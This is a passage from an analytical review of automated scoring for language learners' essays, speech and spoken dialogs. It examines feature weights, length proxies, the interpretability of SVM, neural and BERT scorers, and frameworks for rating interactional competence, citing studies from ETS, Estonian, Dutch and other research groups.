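Lexical variety, if measured as the number of different words, tends to rise with essay length. Suppose the two features correlate at .8 and neither is related to the error rate. Swapping their weights, to 0.2 for length and 0.5 for variety, produces scores that correlate at about .97 with the original ones. Comparing the scores with human ones would therefore give developers little basis for choosing between the formulas.

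Yet the invented essay, which is long but repetitive, would fall from 2.7 to 2.1. Its narrow vocabulary would now lower its score by 0.5 points instead of 0.2. Such essays are rare, so they barely affect the correlation, but the choice of weights matters a great deal to the people who write them.

Real features overlap heavily. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) measured 33 properties of 608 student assignments and found that six combined dimensions accounted for 79.8 percent of the variation in them. Attali and Burstein found that the regression weights for most e-rater features varied moderately between testing programmes, and the weights for two varied a lot. When they used one fixed set of average weights for every programme instead, agreement with human raters was about the same.

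When features overlap, a weight can even change sign. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), language models scored student answers separately for coverage, reasoning and terminology, and the researchers used these scores to predict instructors' grades. The three scores correlated with one another at between .82 and .99. Taken alone, a higher terminology score went with a higher grade. But in the regression on DeepSeek's scores, terminology had a weight of −0.12, because the other two scores already accounted for most of what it shared with the grades. A student who read that weight as advice would wrongly conclude that worse terminology earns a higher grade. With Gemini's scores, the weight was +0.16.

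### Proxies and bad advice

Even a feature with a stable weight and the expected sign may be only a stand-in for good writing, like Page's "proxes". Attali and Burstein note that scores based on essay length alone can agree with human raters' scores almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and that such a system would clearly not be valid. The TOEFL manual lists the number of sentences under content, but the rubric's criterion there is elaboration that supports the purpose of the email, and a candidate can add sentences without elaborating on anything.

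Features designed to avoid measuring an essay's length can still measure it indirectly. E-rater's two most heavily weighted features depended on the number of parts in an essay and the average length of those parts, which multiply to roughly the essay's total length. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) tested a version that gave every feature equal weight. Its scores were just as reliable and correlated significantly less with length, so e-rater could have avoided much of its reliance on length.

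Opaque models do not prevent this. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* studied French certification essays in which the writer's level correlated at .60 with syllables per word, .52 with sentence depth and .43 with sentence length. The models' scores correlated slightly more strongly with such features than the human raters' scores did.

A feature's weight also comes from comparing different people's essays, so it does not predict whether a revision will improve one person's essay. Stronger writers use longer words, but a learner who replaces "use" with "utilise" throughout does not write a better essay. ETS gave e-rater separate filters to flag essays written in bad faith, but it is harder to protect honest learners who treat the scoring formula as writing advice.

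### Choosing features and restricting weights

One remedy is to let experts set the weights. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007), two committees set e-rater's weights for an American national writing assessment. One committee's weights generally produced results much like those of the statistical weights, while the other's produced many consistent differences. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that experts start from the statistical weights and adjust them only somewhat. The difference between the committees also means that expert judgement does not lead to a single correct formula, and the choice of weights can affect groups differently. Attali and Burstein report that TOEFL candidates from Asia had higher organisation scores and lower grammar, usage and mechanics scores than other candidates, so giving grammar more weight would lower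 their relative standing.

Statistical methods can restrict the weights while fitting them. Lasso regression chooses weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the human score of response $i$, $x_{ij}$ is its value on feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how severe it is. A large enough penalty reduces many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Developers can also recode every feature so that higher values should mean better performance, and then forbid negative weights.

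Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2015) at ETS tested these methods on speech in *Feature selection for automated speech scoring*. They used spoken answers of up to a minute from an English test. Human raters had scored each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers extracted 75 features of fluency, pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, grammar and vocabulary. They fitted models to 9,956 answers and tested them on 47,642 answers by other speakers.

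| Method | Features | Share with positive weights | Correlation with human score, one answer | Correlation, speaker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an expert | 12 | 100% | .61 | .78 |
| All features, no restrictions | 75 | 55% | .67 | .86 |
| Stepwise selection | 40 | 65% | .67 | .86 |
| Least squares, no negative weights | 37 | 100% | .66 | .85 |
| Lasso, strong penalty, no negative weights | 25 | 100% | .65 | .84 |

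Without restrictions, 45 percent of the weights had the wrong sign. Forbidding negative weights and cutting the model to 25 features lowered the correlation for single answers by only .02, leaving it above the .62 between two human raters. The expert's model did worse partly because it had only 12 features. But Lasso with 12 features still reached about .63 in preliminary tests, against .61 for the expert's choice, so the expert had also missed some useful features.

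The restrictions make a formula easier to defend, but they are not evidence that its weights are right. If two features measure nearly the same thing, Lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a learner could wrongly conclude that the dropped one is unimportant. When Loukina and colleagues refitted the selected features by ordinary regression, small negative weights returned in four of ten trials. The restricted model also missed part of the construct, because none of the five groups of features covered how well speakers developed the topic, which human raters had considered. Fluency accounted for 53 percent of the total weight.

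### Estonian examination writing

Allkivi (2026), in *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment*, tested whether screening features in advance leads to better models. The models assigned Estonian examination texts to one of four levels, from A2 (basic) to C1 (advanced), on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the scale that European language tests use. Allkivi used 720 texts that had passed the 2017–2020 examinations, 180 from each level, and kept 120 of them for testing. A second test used 398 texts from 2010.

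Allkivi screened nearly 150 features, of which 51 passed. To pass, a feature generally had to differ between neighbouring levels, rise or fall consistently, correlate with level at .2 or more, and not vary so much between types of text that the levels became confused. The last rule is meant to exclude features that depend on the task. For example, an earlier Estonian classifier had relied on second-person verb forms, which later proved to depend on what candidates were asked to write.

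For each kind of model, the table shows the one that did best on the 2010 texts. Accuracy on those texts is the average across the four levels.

| Kind of feature | Features used | Accuracy, 2017–2020 | Accuracy, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, screened | 5 | 87.5% | 76.6% |
| Vocabulary, unscreened | 10 | 91.7% | 75.1% |
| Grammatical forms, screened | 25 | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| Grammatical forms, unscreened | 41 | 95.0% | 69.9% |
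| Errors, screened | 2 | 68.3% | 60.0% |
| Errors, unscreened | 3 | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Text length and word length | 3 | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| All kinds combined, screened | 23 | 97.5% | 79.6% |

Screening made the vocabulary model's accuracy more even across text types. On the B2 texts from 2010, the unscreened model correctly classified 87 percent of argumentative texts but only 63 percent of semi-formal letters, while the screened model classified 83 and 79 percent correctly. For grammatical forms, however, the screened model did worse on both types.

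A model that used only word count, syllable count and average word length did better on the older texts than the combined model with 23 features. Even syllable count and word length alone reached 93.3 and 83.3 percent. But each level had its own examination with a different required length. The A2 texts averaged 47 words and the C1 texts 258, so a program that counts syllables can largely identify which examination a candidate took. A very able candidate who answered a B1 task would still have written about a hundred words. Allkivi warns that word and syllable counts cannot be generalised to less standardised writing, and that some vocabulary measures also depend on length.

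Personal pronouns illustrate a similar problem. They made up 80.5 percent of all pronouns at A2 but 21.8 percent at C1, and the feature passed the screening. However, the A2 tasks included messages to acquaintances and accounts of trips, whereas every C1 text argued about a public or professional issue. The screening could compare types of text within the lower levels but not at C1, where there was only one, so the difference may reflect the type of text rather than the writers' proficiency.

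Named features don't guarantee a readable model either. The combined model was a support vector machine, a classifier that combines features nonlinearly under the standard settings Allkivi used, so people can't read off each feature's contribution as they can in a weighted sum. The length model used logistic regression, which is much easier to follow. Allkivi's models now run in the writing evaluator of ELLE, an open-source platform for learning Estonian, where they are meant to assist expert judgement, not replace it. Error-based scoring is on hold until a better correction tool is available, since the current grammar corrector finds only 55 percent of errors.

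### Speech scored by Dutch examination criteria

In *Towards explainable automatic spoken language assessment*, Marchal, Stuiver and colleagues (2025) at Cito, a Dutch testing institute, started from the rubric instead of a large pool of features. They took their criteria from the guidelines for human raters in the Dutch integration examinations. They chose 21 features to measure word use, grammar, fluency, coherence and pronunciation, including the variety of words, the number of silent pauses and the number of connectives. They tested the design on recordings of people learning English, not Dutch, and human raters had scored these recordings from 1 to 6 using a somewhat different rubric.

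The model was an ordinary linear regression with no further feature selection. One version used only automatic measurements, and another added human annotations of hesitations, other disfluencies and pronunciation errors. The automatic version placed 81 percent of speakers within half a point of their human score, compared with 73 percent for a neural baseline from a public competition on the same recordings. Its typical error was 0.422 points, compared with 0.368, 0.411 and 0.425 for the competition's top three entries. Adding the human annotations reduced the error only to 0.414.

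Most of the stronger weights made sense. Speakers scored higher if they used more varied words and sentence structures, and lower if they made more pronunciation errors. But in the version with annotations, more grammatical errors went with a higher score. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the error count may add no information once the model includes the fluency measures. Another possible reason is that people who say more have more chances to make mistakes, and the error count was not divided by the amount of speech, whereas e-rater divided errors by essay length. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that including the feature makes the scoring less valid, and point out that they could detect the problem only because the model was explainable.

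The feature with the largest weight was the speech recogniser's confidence score for its transcript, used as a measure of intelligibility. The weight is easy to read, but the confidence score comes from a neural network. When Marchal and colleagues examined the scoring errors, they found that confidence was high for some heavily accented speakers whom human raters scored lower, and low for some intelligible speakers because of background noise or false starts. The grammar checker also missed mistakes such as "I am interested to improve my English". They consider the system currently inadequate for high-stakes testing and suggest using automated scoring alongside human raters, or for practice and feedback.

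## How has the content of learners' dialogs been scored?

Speaking tests such as IELTS include a conversation with a human examiner. Litman, Young and colleagues (2016) point out in *Towards Using Conversations with Spoken Dialogue Systems in the Automated Assessment* that most automated tests have left conversation out. Between 2015 and 2020, a few researchers, most of them at ETS, tried to include it in automated tests.

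### Fixed lines, fluency and single turns

In 2015, Evanini, Singh and colleagues at ETS scored the content of learners' answers in a simulated conversation. *Scoring Interactional Aspects of Human–Machine Dialog for Language Learning and Assessment* (Ramanarayanan, Mulholland and Qian, 2019) calls these exchanges "pseudo-dialogues" because the system's lines stayed the same whatever the learner answered. Fixed lines suit a test because they give everyone the same task, but the learner never has to deal with a partner's reaction.

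Litman and colleagues used systems that did react. They gathered 67 conversations between non-native speakers of English and three existing dialog systems, which helped people find a laptop, a restaurant or a bus route. They recruited speakers for the laptop and restaurant systems on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The bus calls came from an earlier research competition, and the callers were dialog researchers from around the world.

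An expert in the CEFR scale listened to the conversations and could assign a level to 55 of them. Even those were often hard to judge. Callers had little to say when a system worked well, and turns averaged only 3.6 recognised words. When it worked badly, the conversation became unnatural and callers had to cut short the long sentences that might have shown their fluency.

The researchers then ran the callers' speech through an existing automated grader. Its developers had trained it on 994 learners' recordings from BULATS, a business English test, and the recordings contained no dialog. The grader measured pitch, energy, and the number and properties of silences, disfluencies, words and speech sounds. Its scores correlated with human grades at .83 on BULATS recordings by other learners and at .59 on the 50 conversations that had both a human and an automated grade.

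The overall correlation of .59 overstates how closely the program's grades matched the expert's among people who used the same system. Much of it comes from differences between the three groups, since the restaurant callers had the lowest average grade from both the expert and the program. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about .37 among people who used the same system. The correlation was .69 for the restaurant system, .41 for laptops and −.11 for buses, where callers spoke only 2.6 words per turn. Because the program measured how callers spoke, a fluent answer would have scored just as well if it answered the wrong question.

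In a 2018 review of the field, Litman and co-authors observed that even tests built on interactive systems often assessed skills that need no interaction, such as pronunciation or grammar. This was partly because of how the systems were designed. A timetable system, for example, would open with "Where are you leaving from?" instead of "How may I help you?" to keep the reply within the vocabulary it could handle, which also left the learner less to do. They added that human examiners follow routines too, so their conversations with learners can also be somewhat artificial.

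In *Human and Automated Scoring of Fluency, Pronunciation and Intonation*, Ramanarayanan, Lange and colleagues (2017) built a practice job interview for learners. They used hand-picked speech features to predict human scores for fluency, pronunciation, and intonation and stress, and their models generally agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But they scored each turn separately and only for delivery, so a learner could score well without following the interviewer's questions.

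### A conversation with a simulated boss

The job interview and the larger study that followed both used HALEF (Help Assistant–Language-Enabled and Free), an open-source dialog system. In a typical system of this kind, a speech recogniser transcribes what the learner says and a second component interprets it. A dialog manager then chooses a reply, which a synthesiser speaks. Because the reply depends on how the system interprets the learner's words, different learners can have different conversations.

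For the 2019 study, Ramanarayanan and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to collect 2,288 conversations in which a learner had to ask a simulated boss, in suitable language, for a meeting to go over some presentation slides. Eight people with long experience of scoring English tests rated the conversations. Three of them, chosen at random, scored each one, so that no fixed group's habits would affect a whole set of dialogs.

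The full rubric had twelve aspects and an overall score. The 2019 paper deals with the overall score and the four aspects of interaction:

- **Engagement** is how far the learner engages with the system and responds thoughtfully.
- **Turn-taking** is whether the learner speaks at appropriate points, without noticeable interruptions or gaps.
- **Repair** is whether the learner starts and completes a repair after a misunderstanding or an error by the system.
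- **Appropriateness** is whether the learner's reactions suit the social situation.

Each score ran from 1 to 4. Raters gave a 0 if the audio was unusable or the answers were empty or off-topic, and the researchers left those dialogs out when training the models.

### From words to a score

The main scorer was c-rater-ML, ETS's engine for scoring the content of short answers. It represents a dialog by recording which items on a long list appear in the learner's words. The examples below come from the invented request "could you review my slides".

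| Feature | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words | "slides", "my slides" |
| Character n-grams | Strings of two to five characters, including spaces | "slid", "y sl" |
| Syntactic dependencies | Grammatical links between words | "slides" as the object of "review" |
| Length | The range into which the number of characters falls | 15 to 30 characters |

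In *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and Cahill (2017) explain that, in school subjects, words are meant to capture the right concepts, dependencies the right relationships between them, and length the right amount of detail. Character strings allow for mistakes, so a pupil who writes "temprature increase" can still get credit for "temperature increased". Each length range covers about twice as many characters as the one before, so dialogs of 260 and 500 characters would share a range, while one of 520 would fall into the next.

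A linear support vector machine (SVM) turns the checklist into a score. In its regression form, it adds up the weights of the features that are present:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad x_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the dialog contains feature } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The standard way to choose the weights is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\ |y_i-\hat{y}_i|-\varepsilon\big)$$

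where $y_i$ is the human score of dialog $i$. The second part ignores errors smaller than $\varepsilon$ and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. The first part keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. Ramanarayanan and colleagues also gave the same features to a small neural network, but the SVM beat it on every aspect.

The SVM was compared with a memory network, which works on the text itself. For each turn, the network takes in the learner's current response, the earlier responses and the system's earlier prompts. It weights the earlier responses and prompts by their relevance to the current response and predicts a score from the result. The dialog's score is the median of these predictions. In training, every turn was labeled with the score of the whole dialog, so a good response in a weak dialog counted as an example of weak performance.

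The researchers divided the dialogs into ten parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that part. The middle columns of the table give QWK between machine and human scores, and the last two give agreement among the human raters.

| Aspect | SVM | Memory network | Both combined | Human, Conger's kappa | Human, Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | .70 | .65 | .72 | .69 | .72 |
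| Turn-taking | .67 | .40 | .70 | .71 | .74 |
| Repair | .60 | .58 | .64 | .73 | .72 |
| Appropriateness | .67 | .58 | .67 | .70 | .72 |
| Overall | .72 | .65 | .72 | .75 | .75 |

Ramanarayanan and colleagues caution that the human and machine figures in each row are not directly comparable, since they are different statistics. QWK compares two lists of scores, while Conger's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha each summarise agreement among several raters, in this case three per dialog from a changing group of eight. The figures therefore don't show that the combined scorer nearly matches a person. The machine's target was probably also easier to match. The 2020 follow-up refers to the median of the human scores, and a median of three is steadier than one rater's score, so a program can match it more closely than the raters match each other.

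The results for repair are the weakest, although human raters agreed about repair as well as they did about most other aspects. Ramanarayanan and colleagues suggest that repair and appropriateness are harder to predict because they are more abstract. The weak results for repair may have a simpler explanation. The rubric covers how the learner dealt with a misunderstanding, but the SVM's features came only from the learner's words, so it could detect a misunderstanding only from phrases such as "no, I meant Friday". Adding the memory network, whose input included the system's prompts, raised QWK for repair by .04, the largest gain in the table.

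The network's low figure of .40 for turn-taking may owe more to how it was tuned than to any general weakness of the design. It gave the right score to 68 percent of dialogs, against 69 percent for the SVM, so its mistakes must have been larger or it must have given the common scores too often. In 2020 the same design reached .62 on the same conversations with almost the same accuracy.

### Politeness, BERT and attention maps

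In *Exploring Recurrent, Memory and Attention Based Architectures for Scoring Interactional Aspects*, Ramanarayanan, Mulholland and Ghosh (2020) applied more models to the same 2,288 conversations. They also added four aspects of topic development: staying on topic, elaborating, structuring the talk and accomplishing the task.

The researchers added features that a learner would recognise, which recorded whether the dialog contained each of nine politeness strategies, such as asking with "could you", softening a request with "I was wondering", thanking, apologising or greeting the boss. They also added BERT and two versions of a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence. They then tried every combination of their six systems' scores and reported the best one for each aspect.

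| Aspect | SVM | SVM with politeness | BERT | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | .66 | .65 | .66 | .69 |
| Elaboration | .69 | .68 | .68 | .72 |
| Structure | .68 | .69 | .67 | .72 |
| Task | .71 | .72 | .71 | .74 |
| Engagement | .70 | .70 | .70 | .73 |
| Turn-taking | .67 | .68 | .70 | .72 |
| Repair | .61 | .61 | .63 | .69 |
| Appropriateness | .67 | .67 | .67 | .69 |
| Overall | .72 | .71 | .71 | .73 |

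BERT never beat the plain SVM by more than .03, and it did slightly worse in three of the nine rows. Combining systems improved the results in every row, but the scores in the last column are probably a little too high. Six systems allow 57 combinations of two or more, and if the researchers chose the best combination using the same test results they report, some of its lead will be due to chance.

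The politeness features raised accuracy by only about one percentage point for structure, turn-taking and appropriateness, and QWK for appropriateness stayed at .67. The SVM already had "could you", "thank" and "sorry" among its words and word pairs, so the new features mostly gave names to information it was already using.

The researchers examined the attention mechanism in one of the recurrent networks to see what the network responded to. The mechanism gives each word in a dialog a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its score on the weighted average of its representations of the words. Maps of these weights highlighted "meeting" for topic, words about reviewing the slides for task, "if you would look" for appropriateness and "wonderful" for the overall score.

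The maps are weak evidence, although the words they highlight are plausible. The researchers chose dialogs that had a median human score of 4 and that the network had scored correctly, so the maps don't show what it attended to when it was wrong. An attention weight also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Ramanarayanan and colleagues take the weight on "wonderful" to suggest that the network rewards a positive intonation, but transcripts don't record intonation. For task and appropriateness, the best combination did not include this network, so the maps for those two aspects don't explain the best scores.

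In the 2020 paper, the researchers conclude that they still need deeper insight into how understandable the scores are, and that this explainability is crucial before anyone deploys such a scorer. They looked briefly at the errors and found that the SVM and BERT generally scored too low, while the memory network and one of the recurrent networks generally scored too high. They left the reasons for later work.

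### Turn-taking without a clock

The rubric defines turn-taking by timing, but every scorer in the 2019 and 2020 studies worked from transcriptions, which recorded the words but not when they were said. Suppose two learners say the same things to a boss who gives the same replies, and one answers promptly while the other leaves long gaps or talks over her. A human rater following the rubric should give them different scores for turn-taking, but a program that has only the transcriptions must give them the same score.

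The SVM probably reached .67 because learners who are good at one part of speaking tend to be good at others. *Speech- and Text-driven Features for Automated Scoring of English Speaking Tasks* (Loukina, Madnani and Cahill, 2017) provides evidence for this from a much larger collection of 153,461 spoken answers by 33,503 test takers. Human raters gave each answer a single score for both content and intelligibility. The researchers predicted these scores from the same kinds of text features, from 33 measures of speech such as rate, pauses and pronunciation, and from both together.

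| Features | Variation explained, general questions | Variation explained, questions about a source |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 33.5% | 43.1% |
| Speech only | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Text and speech | 35.2% | 44.2% |

Pronunciation and fluency counted towards the human scores, but measuring them added less than two percentage points to what the text features could already predict. Loukina and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed a similar result to the overlap between speakers' skills. Transcript length probably contributed too. Test takers had 45 or 60 seconds per answer, so the length of a transcript roughly indicates how fast they spoke.

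Ramanarayanan and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about engagement in 2019. They thought length might indicate a more proficient and talkative speaker, who might in turn be more engaged. They were also unsure how features that ignore sound and vision could help predict engagement. In a separate experiment, reported in *Rushing to Judgement*, Ramanarayanan, Leong and Suendermann-Oeft (2017) asked laypeople to rate callers' engagement from ten-second video clips, which contain evidence that transcripts don't preserve.

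A turn-taking score based on vocabulary will look accurate as long as talkative, proficient learners are also the ones who take turns well. It will be wrong for a proficient speaker who keeps interrupting and for a beginner who speaks in short phrases but times them well. These are the learners for whom a separate turn-taking score would be most informative. A learner with a low score might also be told to work on timing when the program measured only words. The general problem of proxies is worse here because the score is labeled as something the scorer had no access to.

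*Design and Development of a Human-Machine Dialog Corpus* (Ramanarayanan, 2020) describes a collection of conversations with a virtual boss that includes the recorded speech, along with data about the speakers and their experience of the system. Researchers could in principle get the missing timings from recordings like these by measuring gaps and interruptions directly, then test whether a scorer that uses them separates turn-taking from general proficiency.

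### What happens without a clean transcript

A practice application has to score learners from its speech recogniser's output, and recognition errors can make the scores much less accurate. *Using an Automated Content Scoring System for Spoken CALL Responses* (Evanini, Mulholland and colleagues, 2017) tested the ETS content engine on short English answers from German speakers. The engine had to accept correct answers and reject faulty ones, and the paper measured how many times more likely it was to reject a faulty answer than a correct one. With human transcriptions for both training and testing, the ratio was about 52. With the output of a recogniser that got roughly 15 percent of words wrong, it fell to about 9, and to under 6 when the engine was trained only on human transcriptions.

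Speech recognition errors may affect the scores of longer answers less, because a long answer gives the scorer many other words to use when the recogniser mishears one. Loukina and Cahill (2016), in *Automated Scoring Across Different Modalities*, also found that scorers designed for writing did very well on transcriptions of speech and worse on recogniser output, but the drop appeared smaller for a system based on n-grams than for the alternative.

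In 2023, researchers in Japan tested a scorer that worked from learners' recorded speech. They gave 210 learners with intermediate English an oral discourse completion task, in which learners say what they would say in a described situation. The task had several turns, while most earlier studies had used tasks with only one. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, programs computed features of the speech, and a model used these features to produce a score. The researchers trained the model on 80 percent of the data. Its scores exactly matched the human scores 72 percent of the time on the rest.

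They recommended it for low-stakes practice, which seems about right. If each learner was counted once, the test covered only about 42 people, so the true rate of exact agreement could be anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-eighties in percent. Exact agreement also isn't corrected for matches that occur by chance, which are more likely when learners have similar ability.

### What thousands of weights can tell a learner

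The 2019 paper presents its approach as interpretable and cites the SVM's interpretability as a reason for using it. This is fair in a narrow sense, because the score is a sum that anyone with the weights could check. But the paper lists none of the weights, and the system with the best results included a memory network, which has no comparable list of weights.

Publishing the weights would not help much either. Madnani and colleagues extracted about 46,000 features per question from their school answers, and around three times as many of these were character strings as word n-grams or dependencies. The number may be different for the dialogs with the boss, but the features are built the same way. When a learner adds the word "please", with a space on each side, it contains 22 character strings of two to five characters, in addition to the word itself and its pairings with its neighbours.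 Many of these features overlap almost completely, and because the SVM penalises the squares of the weights, it tends to spread the effect of "please" over many small weights instead of giving the word one large weight.

The effect of adding "please" also depends on the rest of the conversation. The checklist records only whether a letter fragment occurs, so the "as" and "se" in "please" add nothing if the learner has already said "was" and "see". The same "please" could therefore add more to one learner's score than to another's, and a truthful explanation of the difference would be a list of letter fragments that has nothing to do with politeness.

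Developers could make the sum more readable by grouping the fragments under the words they came from and showing the words with the largest totals. This might help the developers themselves. If "Friday" counted heavily towards engagement, for instance, they would know that the model had learned something about this particular task. For learners, this dependence on the task is a further drawback. Content scoring of this type generally needs a separate model for each question, and a list of words that raised the score in a request about slides will not help learners with a different task, such as complaining to a landlord.

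The politeness features come much closer to usable feedback, because a learner can act on being told that they never greeted or thanked their boss. Scoring a conversation through annotated features of the interaction itself takes this idea further. In the 2020 study, however, none of the six systems used the politeness features without thousands of unreadable n-grams, so the results do not show how well the nine readable features could have scored appropriateness alone.

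## Can a conversation be scored through named features of interaction?

### What raters look for in paired tests

In some speaking tests, two candidates talk to each other while examiners listen. In *Assessing interactional competence*, Lam, Galaczi and colleagues (2023) sorted the features that testing researchers and raters look for in these conversations into six groups: taking turns, managing topics, showing that one is listening, repairing breakdowns, non-verbal behaviour, and manner, such as how confident a candidate seems. They also compared 23 rating scales from examination boards, universities and research projects. Responding to the partner and keeping a topic going appeared most often, while gaze and gesture appeared in only a few scales.

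Two of their transcripts show the difference between weaker and stronger interaction. In one, intermediate learners discussed what to take to a long queue for concert tickets. One suggested a phone, an umbrella and a guitar in a single turn, and the partner nodded and went on to other items. A list like this leaves little room for a reply, though a rater might blame the partner for dropping the topics. In the other, two advanced learners spent many turns on one picture of a tourist beach. When one said "not only water but", the other supplied "the environment in general".

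Both speakers deserve some credit for that sentence, but all 23 scales score each candidate separately, as admissions tests must. Lam and colleagues accept separate scoring for high-stakes tests and suggest that shared scores are more workable when the aim is feedback.

They also discuss a problem with any scorer based on counting. The testing researcher Fulcher warned in 1993 that scales built on directly observable behaviour, such as the number of long pauses, tend to be more reliable but can reduce scoring to ticking boxes. A long pause may mean that a candidate is searching for a word, or is delaying the refusal of a request, as fluent speakers do. "Yeah" can likewise have a different function during the partner's turn than at the start of the speaker's own. A program that only counts pauses and "yeah"s would miss these differences.

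### A person or a machine as the partner

If a candidate's performance depends on the partner, one remedy is to give every candidate the same partner. In one study, forty test takers each held one discussion with another person and one with a purpose-built spoken dialog system. Four trained raters scored videos of the discussions. When the partner was the system, the raters felt able to judge more features of interaction and viewed the rating process more favourably, but they gave lower scores for most features.

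The lower scores could mean that the system exposed weaknesses a helpful human partner would have covered up, or that it was harder to talk to. Either way, a testing organisation could not treat scores from the two kinds of conversation as interchangeable.

Later systems use LLMs and converse more flexibly. *InteLLA* (Saeki, Takatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated partner that conducts interviews and role-plays by video call. In the study, 75 Japanese university students did one role-play with an English tutor and one with the system, a week apart. Experienced tutors then rated how well the students managed turns and topics. The ratings were about equally reliable whether the partner was a tutor (.767) or the system (.771).

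People did the scoring in this experiment too. InteLLA has an automatic scorer, which agreed closely with human raters on overall proficiency in a separate set of interviews (QWK .929). The scorer rates range, accuracy, fluency, pronunciation and coherence separately, but Saeki and colleagues left the scoring of interaction to future work. More than 10,000 university students have taken the test, which places them in English classes.

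A machine partner also changes the measurements. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, had 78 learners of German look for differences between pictures, once with a classmate and once with a voice-based AI system. With the AI system, the same learners took fewer, longer turns, responded more slowly and spoke for a smaller share of the time, even though the researchers had told the system to keep its turns to one or two sentences. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since classmates could see each other while the AI system used only audio.

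Scheinberg and colleagues computed these measures from automatic transcripts that include a time for every word, so the timing information missing from the earlier ETS dialog studies is now fairly easy to get. But a scorer fitted to conversations between people could wrongly give learners lower scores because their machine partner talked a lot.

### Seventeen features and four labels

In *Interaction Matters*, Gao, Roever and Lau (2024) developed a framework that connects small, visible features of a conversation with broader judgments about it. Annotators mark 17 features in the transcript.

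| Level | Features |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | Reference words ("she"), noun–verb collocations ("make a decision"), code-switching, negotiation of meaning, tense choice, routinized phrases, subordinate clauses |
| Utterances | Backchannels ("uh-huh"), answers to questions, formulaic responses, collaborative finishes, feedback in the next turn |
| Utterances that express uncertainty | "It seems", "might", "likely", and two constructions with verbs such as "think" or "suggest" |

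The annotators also give the whole dialog four labels, each from 1 to 5:

- **Topic management** ranges from stopping the topic at once to extending it into a new context.
- **Tone** ranges from very formal to very informal.
- **Opening** ranges from no greeting to one that suits the social situation.
- **Closing** ranges from an abrupt stop to a summary and a smooth ending.

In an invented exchange, Lin greets a flatmate, Omar, with "Hi, how's it going?" and Omar answers, "Not bad." Lin asks, "Can you do me a favor and read my essay by Friday?" Omar checks, "You mean this Friday?" Lin says, "Yes," and Omar replies, "I might finish it tomorrow." They both say, "See you." An annotator could mark the exchange as follows.

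| Words | Feature |
|---|---|
| "how's it going" | Routinized phrase |
| "Not bad" | Formulaic response |
| "do me a favor" | Noun–verb collocation |
| "You mean this Friday?" | Negotiation of meaning |
| "Yes" | Answer to a question; feedback in the next turn |
| "might" | Expression of uncertainty |
| "it" | Reference word |
| "See you" | Collaborative finish |

The dialog might get a 4 for topic because Omar develops Lin's request. It might also get a 5 for its informal tone, a 4 for its opening, and a 4 for its closing, which is natural but has no summary.

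Some of the features' names are clearer than the instructions for annotating them. The annotation guide defines negotiation of meaning as working out what the other person means, for example by asking for clarification. But it also describes the feature as "appropriate tense to show meaning" and gives the example "I'm going to see". Two careful annotators could therefore mark quite different things as negotiation of meaning.

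### Predicting the labels in English

Gao, Roever and Lau recorded 60 pairs of Chinese speakers of English, who each had two half-hour conversations. They turned the annotators' marks for each feature into a number:

$$x = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \times \frac{c_i}{c_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of words that annotator $i$ marked and $c_{\text{total}}$ is the number of words in the dialog. If one annotator marks four words out of 50 and another marks one, the result is 4/5 × 4/50 + 1/5 × 1/50 = 0.068, while a plain average would be 0.05. The formula gives more weight to annotators who mark more words, because annotators overlooked features more often than they marked too much. It doesn't use the position of each mark, so it can't distinguish the different uses of "yeah".

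Three simple classifiers then predicted each label from the 17 numbers. The researchers measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a label of 4, precision is the share of the model's 4s that were correct, and recall is the share of the true 4s that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The reported F1 score is an average over the five possible values, and a perfect score is 1. Unlike QWK, F1 counts a four-point error the same as a one-point error.

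The classifiers scored about .75 for topic, .79 for tone, and .95 or more for opening and closing. BERT, which used the raw text instead, scored between .57 and .75. Gao, Roever and Lau conclude that the features predict the quality of interaction better than the text does.

The results for opening and closing do not support this. The researchers had only 120 conversations, so they cut them into 625 pieces and gave each piece the labels of its whole conversation. A piece from the middle therefore has a label for a greeting that it doesn't contain. Also, if a share $p$ of the pieces have the same label and a program gives that label to every piece, its accuracy is $p$, its average precision is $p^2$ and its F1 is $2p^2/(1+p)$. For $p$ = .975, these are .975, .95 and .96, which match logistic regression's figures for openings. The random forest's figures for closings fit the same pattern.

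The classifiers may therefore have learned nothing about greetings or farewells except which label is most common. BERT's accuracy for openings was only .719, worse than always choosing the most common label, so beating BERT proves little. The figures for topic and tone do not fit this pattern exactly, but without a comparison against that baseline, it is hard to say how much the features contributed.

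### An overall score for conversations in Chinese

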